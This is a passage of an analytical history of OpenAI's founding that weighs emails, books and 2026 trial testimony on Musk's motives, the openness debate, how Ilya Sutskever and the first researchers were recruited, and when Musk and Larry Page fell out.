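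Altman answered that "many, many AIs" would work to stop the occasional bad actor. That depends on the AIs being fairly evenly matched, as Brockman acknowledged in March 2016 in draft replies to Wired's fact-checker. If one system gets far enough ahead, the others can't restrain it. Even when they are evenly matched, defending may be much harder than attacking, as with a biological weapon, and then giving everyone the same tools makes things worse.

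The founders had already conceded much of this in private. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger, and Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. The "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, he wrote, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

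This is hard to reconcile with Isaacson's account, in which Musk wants OpenAI to be truly open so that lots of people can build on its code. The January emails also support OpenAI's position on openness at the trial. Musk's lawyer told the jury that the charity's mission was the safe, open development of AI, while OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said there was no record of a promise to open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026).

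### What did Musk want?

Musk feared AI before there was a plan for OpenAI. On 19 November 2014 Zuckerberg, who thought Musk was being alarmist, invited him to dinner at his house in Palo Alto with two of Facebook's AI researchers and two other executives. They tried to change his mind but failed. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI lab, told Metz that Musk said, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous."

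Metz writes in the same 2018 article that Musk phoned LeCun a few weeks later to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on self-driving cars at Tesla. Musk could consistently fear superintelligent machines and want self-driving cars, but the call shows that he was competing with Google and Facebook for the same scarce researchers and had a business reason to want more of them nearby.

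Metz had raised this in Wired in 2016, noting that Tesla and SpaceX both needed AI and that Musk's companies could benefit greatly from OpenAI's work. Brockman insisted at the time that the lab wouldn't give its sister companies special treatment. He later testified in court that he and three others from OpenAI had spent several months working on self-driving at Tesla because Musk had asked for their help and it was "pretty clear this was not something we could say no to". One of the group, Andrej Karpathy, then moved to Tesla permanently. All this happened after the founding, so it is better evidence of how Musk used the lab than of why he backed it.

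Musk gave a much simpler explanation in court, telling the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. That can't be literally true if Page said it in July 2015, since Altman had proposed the lab in May and Musk had agreed in June. Isaacson's mistaken date fits Musk's account better than the year Musk gave under oath. Page's attitude may still have mattered a great deal, because Musk had been hearing about it for years. But in an April 2016 reply to The New York Times, Musk gave a different reason. He wrote that the founders had created OpenAI because AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person".

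At the trial, Musk recalled that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI and "there was no counterbalance", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Brockman also spoke of the need for a counterweight to Google and DeepMind. Savitt told jurors that Musk's real concern was winning the race with Google.

Altman testified that Musk wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and have his children inherit that control, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He cited Musk's push for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla as evidence. But OpenAI's own timeline dates those demands to late 2017 and January 2018. In June 2015 Musk had agreed to share control with four other people, so Altman's testimony is better evidence of what Musk came to want than of why he joined.

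In the early emails, Musk's fear of AI and his wish to win are hard to separate. On 22 February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if a company with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. The phrase was unfair but had some basis. According to the *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Hassabis hoped to manage the risks of AI by gathering the best developers in one team, which people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. Altman had used the same comparison when he proposed a second team.

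Hassabis took the founding of OpenAI as a betrayal. In a passage quoted in the *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis had invited Musk and Hoffman to the safety board meeting in good faith, and that they "used what they had heard to double-cross him". The case against Hoffman is weak. He put money into OpenAI, but he wasn't on Altman's list of trustees in June and may have known nothing of the plan when he went to the meeting. Musk didn't need DeepMind's briefing to get the idea for a lab either, but that is hardly a defence, because he had agreed to help start a competitor seven weeks before DeepMind's founders met him at SpaceX on 14 August and told him about their work.

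## Who recruited Ilya Sutskever from Google?

OpenAI's founders wanted Sutskever more than any other researcher. He had started working with Hinton in 2003, after his second year as a mathematics undergraduate at the University of Toronto. He told Haikara, in *This U of T alum is leading AI research*, that he realised before most people that a big enough neural network, trained on enough data, could solve any pattern-recognition problem. In 2012, he, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky trained an image-recognition network on a million pictures, and its success supported his view. By 2015 he was one of the leading thinkers at Google Brain.

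According to *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023), Isaacson writes that Musk and Altman together lured Sutskever away with a $1.9 million salary and a large starting bonus. But the line people remember from the book is Musk's explanation of Larry Page's anger: "Larry felt betrayed and was really mad at me for personally recruiting Ilya". In its headline for Thier's article, Fortune leaves out Altman and says Musk stole Page's top worker.

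### Ten researchers at a winery

In his 2016 Wired article, published five years before *Genius Makers*, Metz described Brockman as doing most of the recruiting. Sutskever came to the Rosewood dinner at least open to leaving Google, which he thought was risky and "a very interesting thing to try".

Brockman then went to Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun were the three pioneers of deep learning, but Hinton now worked for Google and LeCun for Facebook, so Bengio was the only one free to help a competitor. He drew up a list of the best people in the field. Over the next several weeks Brockman contacted as many of them as he could, along with a few others.

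Many liked the idea but were wary of joining. Brockman picked the ten he wanted most and invited them to spend a Saturday at a winery in the Napa Valley. He thought even the drive helped, because people in a car have to talk to one another. In court ten years later, he recalled the group sitting in traffic for an hour and a half before the launch without noticing, which may have been the same trip. At the end of the day he asked all ten to join and gave them three weeks to decide, and nine accepted.

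Musk plays no part in Metz's account of the list, the approaches or the winery. Brockman was evidently Metz's main source here and could have left out a phone call or two, but in 2016 he had little reason to hide Musk's help.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* also shows Brockman running the hiring. On 22 November 2015 he showed Musk the offer letter he had been using, with a salary of $175,000. A separate letter promised each recruit 0.25 per cent of every batch of Y Combinator start-ups they were present for. Musk thought the letter was fine but wanted the default to be a cash bonus that people could exchange for stock in Y Combinator or possibly SpaceX.

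Sutskever was already acting like a founder by then, though he hadn't firmly agreed to leave Google. Altman had proposed on 20 November that he, Musk and Sutskever sit on the board, and two days later Sutskever was helping to choose a name.

### Counteroffers in Montreal

The big companies learned of the project before the founders could announce it and began offering OpenAI's recruits a great deal of money. They made some of the offers at that December's AI conference in Montreal, and Metz reported that Musk and Altman had to delay the announcement. Wojciech Zaremba, who had been an intern at both Google and Facebook, called the sums "borderline crazy" and said companies offered him two or three times his market value.

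The money other companies offered put Zaremba off. He felt they were trying to prevent OpenAI from existing at least as much as they were trying to hire him, and that made him keener to join. Brockman later told Musk that Facebook's AI lab had made Zaremba a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year, roughly seven times the salary in OpenAI's first offer letter.

The announcement finally came on Friday 11 December. At 11:30 that morning Altman wrote to Musk that he had just heard DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill the lab. He added that DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering" researchers at the conference. He wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year to show that OpenAI would look after them.

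Musk replied by first asking, "Has Ilya come back with a solid yes?" He offered to phone anyone who seemed uncertain and said this was his top priority. At 12:15 Altman answered that Sutskever was committed and "just gave his word". Twenty minutes later Altman told Musk the news would go out at 1:30.

Sutskever committed to joining a little over an hour before the launch. Metz's article makes the outcome sound more certain than it was, with nine researchers accepting by the deadline and then staying despite the offers. The emails don't give the original launch date, so they don't show whether the launch was delayed, but by that Friday the founders seem to have been hurrying to get ahead of DeepMind.

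The day after the launch, they raised the founding team's salaries to $275,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers. Brockman listed himself, Sutskever and someone named Trevor, presumably their colleague Trevor Blackwell, as special cases. That probably explains how Sutskever could get the $1.9 million Isaacson reports when the lab was supposed to pay everyone about the same. OpenAI spent a little over $7 million on pay and benefits in its first year, according to The Independent's *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, so Sutskever alone would have accounted for about a quarter of it.

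### What Sutskever turned down

Google offered Sutskever far more than OpenAI did. He testified on 11 May 2026 that he turned down $6 million a year, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v Altman Trial Week 3* (2026) adds that the offer was to work for DeepMind. If so, Google was offering him a move from Google Brain to Hassabis's lab as well as a raise.

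Musk has given two accounts of who was bidding against him. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2023, he said it was "mostly Demis on one side and me on the other" and that Sutskever went back and forth between them (Mollman, 2023, *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever*). At the trial, he said that Page and Brin had repeatedly tried to get Sutskever to stay. Both could be true, since Google owned DeepMind and someone senior presumably had to approve that much money. But Altman's email also names DeepMind, so Hassabis's lab probably led the bidding against Musk.

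The $6 million is a bit more than three times the salary Isaacson gives. This matches what Sutskever told The New York Times years earlier, that he had turned down offers worth "multiple times" what he accepted at OpenAI.

Sutskever told Metz in 2016 that Google had made staying very compelling, and that he chose OpenAI partly for its strong group of people and "to a very large extent, because of its mission". He told Haikara the decision was extremely difficult. He was very happy at Google Brain, and staying would have involved no risk.

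Sutskever gave up about $4 million a year to join OpenAI, which makes it easier to believe that he moved for the mission. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2015 and had no shares to give him, though he now owns a stake in it worth about $7 billion.

None of these explanations mentions Musk. That doesn't rule out his influence, because he may have been part of the "strong group of people", and a mission is more attractive when someone has promised to pay for it. But Sutskever was worried about him. In early texts to Brockman, which came out at the trial, he wrote that Musk might spend half a day a week with them and that the work could become very stressful. He added that this would be hard to stop because Musk would be "bankrolling it". Lopatto and Lawler reported the texts without a date. If Sutskever sent them before he accepted, Musk was one of his reasons for hesitating.

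### How much of the recruiting did Musk do?

According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), Musk told the jury that he had come up with the idea and the name for OpenAI, "recruited the key people" and taught them everything he knew. He named Sutskever as someone he had recruited.

Altman says he approached Sutskever himself, after people kept recommending him. By his account, he "stalked" Sutskever at a conference and pitched him an AGI lab in a hallway, and the two agreed to have dinner. Dyos (2025), in *Sam Altman says he ‘stalked’ his OpenAI cofounder*, dates this to 2014, months before Altman proposed the lab to Musk. The date may be imprecise, because Altman's remark about 2014 was that hardly anyone took AGI seriously then. He also told the story after Musk had sued him, and it credits him with making the first approach. But the story is plausible,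 since Altman also arranged the Rosewood dinner.

Brockman also came through Altman. He testified that when he was leaving Stripe he told Altman he was thinking about "doing an AI thing", and Altman said he was too. Musk's claim to have recruited the "key people" therefore looks weak, because Brockman then found most of the researchers using Bengio's list.

Musk has a much better claim to have helped persuade Sutskever. He told Fridman that recruiting Sutskever was one of his toughest hiring battles ever, and the "linchpin" of OpenAI's success. On launch day, he asked about Sutskever in particular. He offered to call anyone uncertain "personally too", and the "too" suggests he had already called Sutskever. Even Altman said in September 2023, before the lawsuit, that Musk was "definitely a talent magnet" in the early days.

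But Musk was asking Altman whether Sutskever had made up his mind, and Altman passed on the answer, which suggests Musk wasn't handling Sutskever on his own. Metz and colleagues credit the backers and founders as a group, writing that "they poached" him from Google, and that fits the emails better than Musk's version does.

Musk's money helped recruit Sutskever, but less directly than a reader would infer from Isaacson's salary figure. OpenAI could not outbid Google and didn't try to. But Musk had guaranteed the $1 billion, and a scientist leaving a safe job would want to know that his new lab could pay its bills for more than a year or two.

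Brockman did the daily hiring before and after the launch. Musk's message to the new team that Friday afternoon reads like one from a backer who expected others to do the hiring. He congratulated them, told them recruitment was their most important concern, and offered to help with it. He also advised them to look for brilliant people who hadn't finished their degrees.

In February 2016 Brockman was trying to recruit Ian Goodfellow, whom he considered the best person at Google Brain. Google was paying Goodfellow $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year, and Brockman worried about what would happen if the company started "throwing around the numbers they threw at Ilya". He asked Musk for guidance on pay, and Musk replied, "Let's go higher." Brockman said he would work out the specifics with Altman. Goodfellow joined that spring.

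It's fair to say that Musk helped recruit Sutskever, and perhaps that Sutskever wouldn't have come without him, but not that Musk recruited him alone. "Recruited the key people" is mostly wrong as a description of how OpenAI got the rest of its first team.

### When did Page stop speaking to Musk?

Musk has consistently linked the end of his friendship with Page to Sutskever's recruitment. He told Isaacson that Page refused to spend time with him after Sutskever left. On the podcast he said they broke over OpenAI, and that he thought "the key moment was recruiting Ilya Sutskever". In court he said Page refused to speak to him again after the recruitment.

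Metz and colleagues write that Musk and Page stopped speaking earlier, soon after the July 2015 quarrel and before the Rosewood dinner. If that's right, Sutskever's move to OpenAI can't be why Page cut Musk off, because Sutskever didn't commit until December.

The reporters don't give a source for this point. The party guests they interviewed would know more about what the two men said that night than about when they last spoke. Page came to the DeepMind safety board's meeting in August, so the two were at least willing to sit in the same room a month after the quarrel. According to Thier, Fortune still listed them among business leaders who were best friends in 2016, though this probably shows only that its editors hadn't heard about the quarrel.

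Musk's version is also open to doubt because it suits him. In it, Page ended their friendship, and Musk mattered enough to the hiring for Page to blame him. Page has not given his own account.

The two explanations may each give one man's reasons. Musk called the insult "the last straw", so he may have given up on Page because of the quarrel, and Page would then have given up on Musk over losing Sutskever. If so, the friendship cooled in the summer and ended in the winter, a few months later than the Times reporters said. This seems more likely than Musk misremembering why a close friend dropped him, since he has given his account several times, once under oath.

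Page's anger isn't good evidence of who did the recruiting. Musk, unlike Altman and Brockman, was a friend who had slept at his house, so Page would have taken Musk's involvement personally no matter who called Sutskever.
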